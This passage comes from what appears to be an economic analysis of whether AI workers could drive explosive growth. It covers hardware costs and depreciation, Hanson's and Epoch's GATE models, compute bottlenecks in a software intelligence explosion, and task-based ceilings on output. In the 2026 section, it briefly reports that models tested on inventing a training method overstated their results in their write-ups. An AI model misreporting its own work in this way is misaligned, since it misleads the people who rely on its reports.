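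These tasks had clear instructions and all the necessary files, which many jobs don't provide. Another AI model judged the results and agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons. AI workers also have to compete with people who use AI. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with AI-assisted experts, its net value per unit of energy fell by 70 percent.

Harder work costs more, and the price depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the average cost of a long AI research task ranged from $3.90 to $89.90 across models. The most expensive model, Opus 4.7, scored 0.790, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to speed up the already heavily optimized training of a small language model. Each further 1 percent improvement took people roughly $2,500 of labor. Agents were more cost-effective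 than people only up to a budget of between zero and $3,000, depending on the model, and most of their spending went on computing for experiments.

The running cost of an AI system also leaves out the labor of the people who work with it. For the engineering agents in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), electricity was the smallest cost and human labor the largest, because someone had to write and calibrate a way of checking the results for each new type of task. An automatic check can be reused for any number of later runs, but if a person has to review each result, the number of people available still limits the amount of useful AI work, however cheap computing becomes.

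### How long the hardware lasts

Evidence is mixed on whether chips last as long as Erdil and Besiroglu assume. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites an unnamed Google architect who estimated that chips last one to two years under typical AI workloads and three at most. But *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that chips in the French supercomputer Jean Zay are busy 85 to 94 percent of the time for five or six years, then do lighter work for several more. This is stronger evidence than the anonymous estimate, although conditions in commercial data centers may be harsher.

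Chips lose most of their market value before they stop working. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the second-hand price of Nvidia's V100 had fallen by 99.4 percent since its release in 2018, and that of the A100 by 84.2 percent since 2020. These are average declines of about 48 and 27 percent a year. Yet the V100s, by then priced at $60 each, could still run a large language model.

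The large cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years would be more realistic, and estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Fortune (2025) reported. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own estimate, according to the National Law Review.

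The growth model depends on how many AI workers the hardware can run, not what it would sell for. When a better chip comes out, the old one loses value but can do as much work as before. Erdil and Besiroglu hold the price of new AI workers constant, so counting this loss of value as a loss of workers would include the cost of technological progress but not the benefit. However, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that an old chip stops being useful when its electricity and cooling cost more than its work is worth. Owners may also replace working chips early if they can't get more electricity, because a newer chip can do more with the same supply.

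The next table shows the saving rate needed for 30 percent growth. The first column of results comes directly from the formula. The other two columns add depreciation to the same equations, with other capital losing 5 percent a year.

| Price of one AI worker | No depreciation | One sixth of AI workers lost each year | One third lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 9% | 13% | 16% |
| $15,000 | 20% | 28% | 35% |
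| $60,000 | 53% | 75% | 93% |
| $150,000 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

A six-year life corresponds roughly to a loss of one sixth a year, and a three-year life to a loss of one third. Erdil and Besiroglu's assumption that the rate is far below 30 percent therefore looks too optimistic. But a higher rate would prevent explosive growth only if AI workers were expensive to begin with.

### Hanson's model of falling computer prices

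*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) models an economy in which computers keep getting cheaper. There are many kinds of jobs, and doing any one of them better makes the others more valuable. At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes people in the remaining jobs more productive, so wages rise. As prices fall, computers take over more jobs, and once they do most of them, wages can start falling about as fast as computer prices.

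The switch from people to computers could be quick. In one example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job fairly hard to automate (the 75th percentile) as in one fairly easy to automate (the 25th). If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, computers go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters in four years.

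In the simplest version, with steady growth,

growth rate of output = (a + v · n + m · p) / (1 − k − m)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights of human labor, computers and other capital in production are v, m and k. Hanson sets a at 1 percent and n at 1.5 percent, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 35 percent. With v = 0.25, m = 0.02 and k = 0.5, output grows by 4.3 percent a year. If computers can do everything people do, labor's weight moves to computers, so v falls to zero, m rises to 0.27, and output grows by 45 percent a year.

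Almost all of this increase depends on falling prices. If p were zero, growth with machine intelligence would be only 4.3 percent, the same as before. For growth of 30 percent, prices have to halve about every 3.2 years. They have recently fallen faster than that. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that the price of a given amount of GPU computing falls by 30 percent a year, which halves it in just under two years. Unlike the model by Erdil and Besiroglu, Hanson's needs falling prices, because he assumes strongly diminishing returns.

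Falling prices also give investors a reason to wait. A computer has to earn enough to cover the interest on its price and its loss of value. With interest at 5 percent and prices halving every two years, it has to earn about 40 percent of its price each year. The model leaves out physical wear and assumes that computers can be produced instantly, so it can't show whether supply would keep up with demand.

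Faster growth also raises the return that investors require. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argues that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. With his standard parameter values, growth of 30 percent a year in consumption per person requires a return of about 33 percent. Every funded project would have to earn at least that much. A technology that improved only a few industries would not sustain this growth, because investors would soon run out of projects that earn the required return. AI that could do nearly any job might sustain it, but AI limited to office work might not.

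### GATE and its critics

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model from a research group that studies AI trends, includes some of the supply problems that Hanson left out. Investment buys computing power and pays for research on better chips and software. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and AI workers do those tasks with the computing power left over from training. Their output then pays for more investment.

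In *GATE*, expanding computing power twice as fast costs more than twice as much, because suppliers cannot grow quickly. Chip factories, for example, take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. Computing hardware depreciates about 30 percent a year. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

The planner invests far more in AI than the world actually does. With the default settings, it would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, and the world economy would grow by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call that growth rate extremely unlikely, although they worked on the model. When they made investors uncertain about how much AI could automate and let them ignore most of the benefits to others, initial investment fell from 24 to about 15 percent of gross world product, still far more than the world was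 spending.

Potlogea and Ho think the gap is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they aren't sure what explains it. One reason for the gap may be that the model lets AI software replace human labor in every task without robots or other equipment, which Epoch AI acknowledges is unrealistic. The model's planner is also certain to get full automation if it spends enough, while real investors may lose their money. The results are therefore better evidence of how much AI workers would be worth if they could do every job than of how many AI workers companies will build.

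The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were astonished by how high the model's 23 percent forecast was, while some AI researchers find the model too conservative because it rules out very rapid improvement through software alone. The economist Ben Golub praised it in a review for Epoch AI, but disputed that AI workers accumulate. In his view, algorithms and specialised hardware accumulate, while companies switch individual AI workers on and off as needed. Unlike people, who still exist and can have ideas after losing their jobs, AI workers may not run at all when the hardware has no profitable work to do.

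Golub also questioned the model's fixed elasticity of substitution between human and AI labor. An AI system that now does routine work for an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee, so the elasticity could change during the forecast.

### Who pays for the hardware

Spending on hardware is growing quickly from a small base. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of this is not for AI. The 2026 total is about 0.6 percent of GWP. In the scenario with a 20 percent saving rate, where 70 percent of investment goes to AI workers, the world spends 14 percent of its output on them. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 80 percent a year,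 it would reach 14 percent of today's GWP in a little over five years.

The large technology companies could not pay for this from their current profits and would need lenders, which a growing population did not. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than they bring in. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned that the complexity of AI financing makes trouble at one company more likely to spread.

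Continued lending depends on what the hardware earns, and estimates of that differ widely. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calculates that a $3 million rack of 72 chips could pay for itself in about a year. The calculation uses October 2025 list prices for short-term rental and assumes that customers rent the rack all year. But Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. That leaves $4 billion for electricity, staff and investors. If chips last only three years, instead of the five or six assumed in company accounts, revenue did not cover their loss of value.

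Current returns are therefore far below the $1.50 a year per dollar invested that 30 percent growth would require at a saving rate of 20 percent. Today's systems can't yet do most jobs, so these returns don't show that AI workers able to do them would be unprofitable. But for now, the number of AI workers is growing because investors expect much higher returns later, and a loss of confidence could interrupt that growth before AI workers produce enough to pay for more of them.

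### Slow starts and lasting limits

Money can't immediately buy more hardware if suppliers are already at capacity. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, as reported by Asianet Newsable, lists delays in connecting data centers to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than their grids can now supply, and companies will not build all of them. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI work, so companies can afford to pay more for it but may still have to wait. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* mainly finds that the time needed to get power matters more than its price.

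The agency expects data centers to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, which is growth of 15 to 16 percent a year. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. If each AI worker needs 10^15 calculations per second, as in the brain estimate, the extra electricity for AI could run about 100 million of them around the clock on H100 chips, not counting electricity for cooling. They could do as much work as perhaps 400 million full-time employees, compared with a world workforce of more than 3 billion. More efficient chips and software would raise the number. The projection is based on governments' stated policies rather than on what countries might build if each AI worker earned several times its cost.

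Shortages like these mostly delay the start of faster growth. Companies can build more factories, power plants and grid connections, and high returns would encourage them to. But the time it takes to build things also slows growth permanently, because every round of reinvestment has to wait. Erdil and Besiroglu find that their argument still holds with delays of a few years, which reduce growth only slightly. The reduction may be larger. In their model, growth that would otherwise be 30 percent falls to about 20 percent if every investment takes two years to produce anything. It falls to about 7 percent if the delay is 20 years, roughly the time a child takes to become a worker.

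The physical limit on the number of AI workers is much higher. *GATE* limits computing by the heat it gives off, assuming that it uses 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth and the most efficient chips possible with current types of circuits. That would be enough for almost 7 quadrillion AI workers, using the same estimate for the brain. Even with chips a thousand times less efficient, there could be nearly 7 trillion, or more than 800 for every person alive.

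## Whether more AI workers would produce ideas as more people did

Kremer's simple model gives every person the same chance of inventing something, and premise 4 extends this assumption to AI workers. But the historical data cover only people, and each additional person contributed to the search for ideas in ways that an additional copy of an AI model might not. However, some of the AI workers' ideas can improve the workers themselves, which is an advantage that people never had.

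### What an additional person contributed

As populations grew, people settled in different places and took up different trades, so they came across different problems. Someone farming dry land had reason to think about irrigation, and someone firing pots about kilns. Most people also worked with their hands and had some land or tools, so an additional person could usually try out ideas as well as come up with them.

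People who had never met also worked separately on the same problem, which helped because they made different mistakes. If ten inventors each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one solves it is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If ten copies of an AI model each have the same 10 percent chance but all make the same mistakes, their combined chance is still only 10 percent. Real AI systems fall somewhere in between, because their answers are partly random and users can give each copy different instructions.

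A larger population also has more exceptional members. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) quotes the economist Simon Kuznets, who expected population growth to produce more geniuses. If ability follows a bell curve, the most able of 1,000 people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the most able of a million about 4.9. A million copies of one AI model are equally able, but their owner can choose to copy the best model available.

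Copies can also learn from each other more easily than people can. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes workers who can copy themselves instantly and share everything one copy learns. A company that keeps a model's files won't lose the model's skills, as Tasmania's small population may have lost some of its own.

### How much copies would duplicate one another's work

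The estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research, λ/φ, is based on research done by people. If copies of an AI model duplicated more work than people do, λ would be lower, but φ could stay the same, since ideas would be no harder to find. Halving λ would reduce the returns to 0.16. A fully automated economy would then have to double about 27 times, instead of 14, for its growth rate to rise tenfold. Growth would still accelerate, because any returns above zero are enough when people can accumulate every other input.

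Duplication also depends on how people organise research. A thousand copies of an AI will probably overlap if they all look for the same improvement, but may hardly overlap if they work on unrelated problems. Klüppel and Knott, cited by Almeida and colleagues, found no sign that ideas were getting harder to find but did find heavy duplication. They suggest that research productivity in the United States fell partly because companies managed research badly. If so, well-coordinated AI workers might do better than people, but adding more of them to badly organised research would achieve little.

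Another objection is that many weak researchers may not add up to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the standard research equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

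Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. Researchers need the results of all the tasks, and more work on one is a poor substitute for work on another. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labor on half the tasks would raise research output to at most six times what people could produce alone. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. These limits are the author's calculations from the model. The number of AI workers therefore matters most once they can do nearly all the tasks.

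### The loop that population never had

In the population loop, a better plough fed more people, but it didn't make anyone better at inventing. When AI systems improve AI software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, before economic output grows.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from an Oxford research institute, asks whether this loop could accelerate with a fixed number of chips once AI can do all of AI research. Let A be the quality of the software. If doubling A allows the same chips to do twice as much research, then research effort is proportional to A, and

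growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · A^λ = A^(λ−φ)

Software progress accelerates if the returns to research, λ/φ, exceed 1. 80,000 Hours describes the same test as whether doubling research effort on AI algorithms at least doubles their quality. This condition is much stricter than the one for a fully automated economy, λ/φ + β > 1, because here the number of chips does not grow.

Researchers usually estimate these returns by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Forethought reviewed evidence from several fields and estimated that the computing language models need for the same performance halves about every six months. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. According to Tadepalli, Forethought's estimates of the returns range from 1 to 4.

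Tadepalli's own estimate concerns the computing needed to run AI systems, which determines how many AI researchers a company can have. Several measures of efficiency together imply improvement by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two growth rates gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

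The next table shows what some of the estimates Tadepalli lists would imply if AI did all the research, no research was duplicated (λ = 1), and the first doubling of software efficiency took six months. The last two columns are the author's own calculations.

| Basis of the estimate | Returns to software research | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
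| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.15 | 10.3 years |
| Threshold for acceleration | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 | 0.96 | 4.1 years |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Over this range, returns just above 1 give almost the same result as returns of exactly 1, so crossing the threshold does not by itself produce a sudden explosion. Duplication matters more here than in the whole economy. If copies of a model halved λ, returns of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

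In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) describe how far the loop might go, citing an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. A million-fold improvement, on his estimate, might turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million that are much more capable and think 120 times as fast as a person. Faster thinking would avoid some duplication, since a faster researcher can build on earlier results instead of working on the same problem as another researcher. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. 80,000 Hours reports that Davidson thought the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one was also possible.

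The loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself in 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after scores on the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and the fourfold figure is probably too high. However, the effect of each point seems to be increasing, so the 9 percent average may understate the loop's current strength.

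Tadepalli also finds that the loop accelerates in 49 percent of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the data, but warns against reading this share as the probability of an intelligence explosion. A better measure of efficiency would be the most useful new evidence, because efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates.

If each new AI system takes months to train, researchers also have to wait to benefit from an improvement. Forethought replies that better algorithms also shorten training, so each generation could take less time to train than the last. It is harder to answer the objection that AI research may need more computing power for experiments, because the estimates above credit researchers with progress that may also have depended on having more chips.

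### Compute as a partner of research labor

AI researchers can think of a new training method without running it, but usually need to train a model to find out whether it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, leaving 10 percent for the final training of its products. If the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold and the number of chips stays the same, most of their ideas may have to wait to be tested.

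Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace computing. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from

ln(research compute / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The method relies on companies responding to prices. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company should use more computing per employee, and the increase should be larger when the elasticity, σ, is higher. The first version of the regression gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, companies would respond to the doubling by using about six times as much computing per employee (2^2.58). With an elasticity this high, more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing,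 perhaps by designing experiments more carefully.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing. Leading AI models have become much larger, so testing an idea near the scale of a company's best model takes far more computing than it did a few years ago. Whitfill and Wu divide research computing by the computing used for training, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This version gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error, and would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

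The two versions give different results because the price of computing fell sharply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, this suggests that they were replacing labor with it. But if they needed near-frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive, they spent more because they could not do without them.

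It isn't clear from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing for each company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a serious weakness in the second version. The first version has better data but is less stable than it appears. Its elasticity fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, though with a standard error of 0.10, it could be slightly above 1.

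This threshold matters a great deal for the software loop. In the notation used above, Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive software progress with a fixed number of chips are:

| Elasticity between research labor and compute | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ/φ > 1 divided by labor's share in research |
| Below 1 | φ < 0, so ideas become easier to find |

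The last condition is implausible, because people could then have produced an explosion without AI. The middle one is demanding too. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give computing a weight of about two thirds in research and labor the remaining third. When AI workers multiply, only the labor part of research effort grows. This cuts the effective returns implied by Ho and Whitfill's estimates of input growth from about 0.96 to about 0.32, which is below the threshold.

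Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an objection by Epoch AI that falls between these positions. If labor and computing are complements, software progress could still accelerate for a while before a shortage of computing stopped it. How long this would last depends on the elasticity, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of it. It pointed out that inputs in the rest of the economy are often hard to replace.

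Better algorithms could let the same chips run more experiments by reducing the compute each one needs. But Whitfill and Wu observe that the number of near-frontier experiments does not change if algorithms make the best model and the experiments more efficient by the same factor. In that case, AI researchers would have to learn more from small experiments than people do. If they could predict from a model a thousandth of the size whether a method would work at full scale, they could test a thousand times as many ideas.

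Small experiments may be a poor guide to progress in large models, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that training methods improved the efficiency of large models by a factor of about 2.5 a year, compared with 1.5 for small ones. Some past software improvements may therefore have been valuable only because companies were also using more chips. AI systems improving AI software on a fixed number of chips would lose this benefit.

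### Fields that help one another

In practice, the number of chips would not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research fields, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. That loop resembles the old population loop, but the links between fields add another source of growth.

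Growth becomes superexponential if the two kinds of loop together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The general condition uses a table of numbers. Each number gives the percentage by which progress in one field speeds up when the level of another rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1. (The eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an increase after it has spread from field to field.)

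With only two fields, the condition is simple. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software progress by a percent and chip progress by c percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up software progress by b percent and chip progress by d percent. If a and d are both below 1, neither field can accelerate alone. They accelerate together if

b · c > (1 − a) · (1 − d)

The left side is the product of the two links between the fields, and the right side is the product of the amounts by which each field falls short of accelerating by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a and d are both 0.8, which makes the right side 0.04. Links of 0.3 in each direction are then enough, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but links of 0.1 are not, since their product is only 0.01. If automation raises a to 0.96, the right side falls to 0.008, and links of 0.1 become enough. A little help from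 other fields can therefore make a large difference once software research is close to accelerating by itself.

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. Within six years the economy reaches a singularity, where the equations give infinite values. More importantly, growth can accelerate even though people still do nearly all the research outside software.

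The result depends most on the simulation's assumption that software research is fully automated. The assumption that 5 percent of other research is automated is modest by comparison. The model also needs high enough returns to software research, and the simulation's pace is based on recent trends in AI progress. The objection about computing for experiments applies to those trends, because AI companies were adding chips quickly while software improved. However, a shortage of experiments matters less in this model than in one with a fixed number of chips, since higher output can pay for more chips.

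The return on chip research also matters because chips are useful in many other fields. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. Computing power therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment, a far higher return than in the economy as a whole.

So far there is little evidence that the economic loop is strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still provide most of the money they spend. The loop could therefore work within a few companies before it has much effect on GWP.

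Davidson and colleagues find that tasks AI can't do don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli uses METR's estimates of the length of task that AI can complete to model how fast it advances. In this model, each doubling of the length automates about 60 percent of the research work people still do. By this estimate, automation at recent rates is more than three times as fast as an accelerating software loop requires. The calculation assumes that long tasks are hard for AI only because they are long. But a short decision that requires good judgment could remain difficult even when AI can complete projects lasting weeks.

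Almeida and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion. In their simulations, based on US data, AI caused an economic explosion only under particular and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameters. But they set aside artificial general intelligence as science fiction and mainly treated AI as something that makes human research more productive. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt that better research tools would be enough to cause an explosion, but it is weaker evidence about AI workers that could replace human researchers.

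### Mathematics, AI research and laboratory science in 2026

AI had produced major new ideas by the end of 2026, most clearly in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported. These results rule out the view that AI can only repeat or recombine what people have already fully worked out.

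OpenAI had also given an unreleased model a much larger set of about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that the company posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent. This result is close to what premise 4 requires, since more AI labor led directly to more discoveries. Duplication was probably low because the model could work on each problem separately.

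Mathematics suits AI workers unusually well, though. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a language designed for this, such as Lean. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published two months earlier, had suggested that AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress remained slow in fields where results are harder to check.

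AI research is a harder case. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

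This is only one task, and the result may soon be out of date because AI has improved quickly. But the task calls for the kind of idea that the software loop depends on. The models had to choose which ideas were worth an expensive experiment, whereas the mathematical model could pursue many lines of reasoning without experiments. A lack of feedback doesn't fully explain the difficulty, since the models could measure whether a method worked.

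AI may be better at improving existing methods than at inventing new ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows why this could lead to a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training an AI model, and AI workers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce its cost to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on human researchers improving the other process.

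In laboratory science, testing already seems to be delaying some of the ideas that AI helps produce. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing become the bottleneck.

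These are scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow even while the number of tested ideas rises. Still, a growing backlog is what one would expect if hypotheses and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. The farmer in the population loop could test an idea in the next growing season, on land the farmer already worked. An AI worker that only writes hypotheses adds to the queue for someone else's laboratory, so in experimental fields the substitution step also requires both AI that can run experiments and the equipment to run them.

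## Whether ideas would still raise output when other inputs are scarce

In the population loop, an additional person could do almost any kind of work, from ploughing to nursing a child, so people could move to whatever work was short of workers. Each new person also consumed part of the extra output. AI workers may do only some kinds of work, leave the rest to people, and depend on land, energy and laws that change slowly. Premise 5 is that ideas would still raise output in such an economy. Whether they would depends on how heavily production depends on inputs that AI workers can't supply.

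### Fixed inputs that slow growth or stop it

The fitted loop also had a scarce input, land. But Kremer's equation, output = A · p^α, assumes that people can replace land fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Fixed land therefore slows the growth of output but never stops it. For example, if land's share is one third, a thousand times as many people on the same land, with the same technology, produce 100 times as much.

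With an elasticity below 1, a fixed input caps output. If the elasticity between people and land were 0.5 and land started with the same share, even an unlimited number of people could only triple output.

Technology also improved the use of land. In Kremer's equation, technology (A) multiplies everything, so a better crop raises the yield of every field. Ideas that improve only the work AI does don't have this effect. Premise 5 therefore holds only if AI workers are good substitutes for the scarce inputs or if ideas make those inputs more productive. The historical fits can't show whether either is true of an AI economy, because Kremer's equation assumes both for people and land.

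### A ceiling on output

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones divide production into many tasks. Machines do the automated tasks, and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the scarcest tasks limit total output.

This leads to Baumol's cost disease. Industries that improve quickly become cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Slowly improving industries take up a growing share of the economy, so overall growth comes to depend on them.

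Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output could rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

maximum gain = (1/q)^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and q is the share of total costs spent on unimproved tasks. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1. If unimproved tasks account for 10 percent of costs, unlimited growth in the inputs to the other tasks raises output at most tenfold. Increasing those inputs tenfold raises output 5.3-fold, and increasing them a hundredfold raises it 9.2-fold.

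At 30 percent growth a year, output takes almost nine years to increase tenfold, so a bottleneck can cap the level of output without preventing a period of explosive growth. The next table gives the ceiling for other values and the number of years output would take to reach it at 30 percent growth. The figures are this report's own calculations from the formula.

| Share of inputs left unimproved | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
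|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times (1 year) | 2 times (3 years) | 4 times (5 years) |
| 25% | 1.8 times (2 years) | 4 times (5 years) | 16 times (11 years) |
| 10% | 2.7 times (4 years) | 10 times (9 years) | 100 times (18 years) |
| 5% | 3.6 times (5 years) | 20 times (11 years) | 400 times (23 years) |

This would happen only if the economy approached the ceiling quickly. In the tenfold example, reaching nine times the starting output requires 81 times as much of the improved inputs, and for output to grow 30 percent a year, the inputs would have to increase that much in a little over eight years. If automation takes fifty years instead, the same tenfold increase adds less than 5 percentage points a year to growth.

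### When workers move to the remaining tasks

The formula holds the unimproved inputs fixed. But if AI takes over most tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the remaining ones. Erdil and Besiroglu find that this raises the gain in the example from tenfold to a hundredfold, because the last tenth of tasks gets ten times as many workers. Retraining makes this possible for some jobs, but it can't add to scarce land, and a law may allow only licensed doctors to prescribe drugs.

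If machines are so plentiful that the automated tasks no longer hold anything up, and workers can move freely, then

output = A · L · u^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of workers and u is the fraction of tasks that people still do. With σ = 0.5, output is proportional to 1/u². If firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year for as long as this continues. In a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, although the fraction of tasks they do shrinks toward zero.

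The task model offers another explanation of the steady growth since about 1900. According to Premise 2, growth stopped accelerating because higher output no longer led to more people. In the task model, growth can stay constant because firms remove weak links at a constant pace. AI would then raise growth only if it sped up or completed automation.

Aghion and colleagues also apply the model to research. As machines take over research tasks, a fixed number of scientists can concentrate on the tasks that remain, which permanently raises growth but does not make it accelerate. If machines do all the research tasks, however, income in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

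Erdil and Besiroglu point out that automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose that firms automate 1 percent of the original tasks each year instead of 1 percent of those remaining. With σ = 0.5, output grows by about 4 percent in the year when the human share falls from 50 to 49 percent of tasks, by 23 percent when it falls from 10 to 9, and by 56 percent when it falls from 5 to 4. A long period of ordinary growth during automation is therefore weak evidence that no burst will follow. But the burst depends on firms automating the hardest tasks as quickly as the easy ones.

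### Growth paths with weak links

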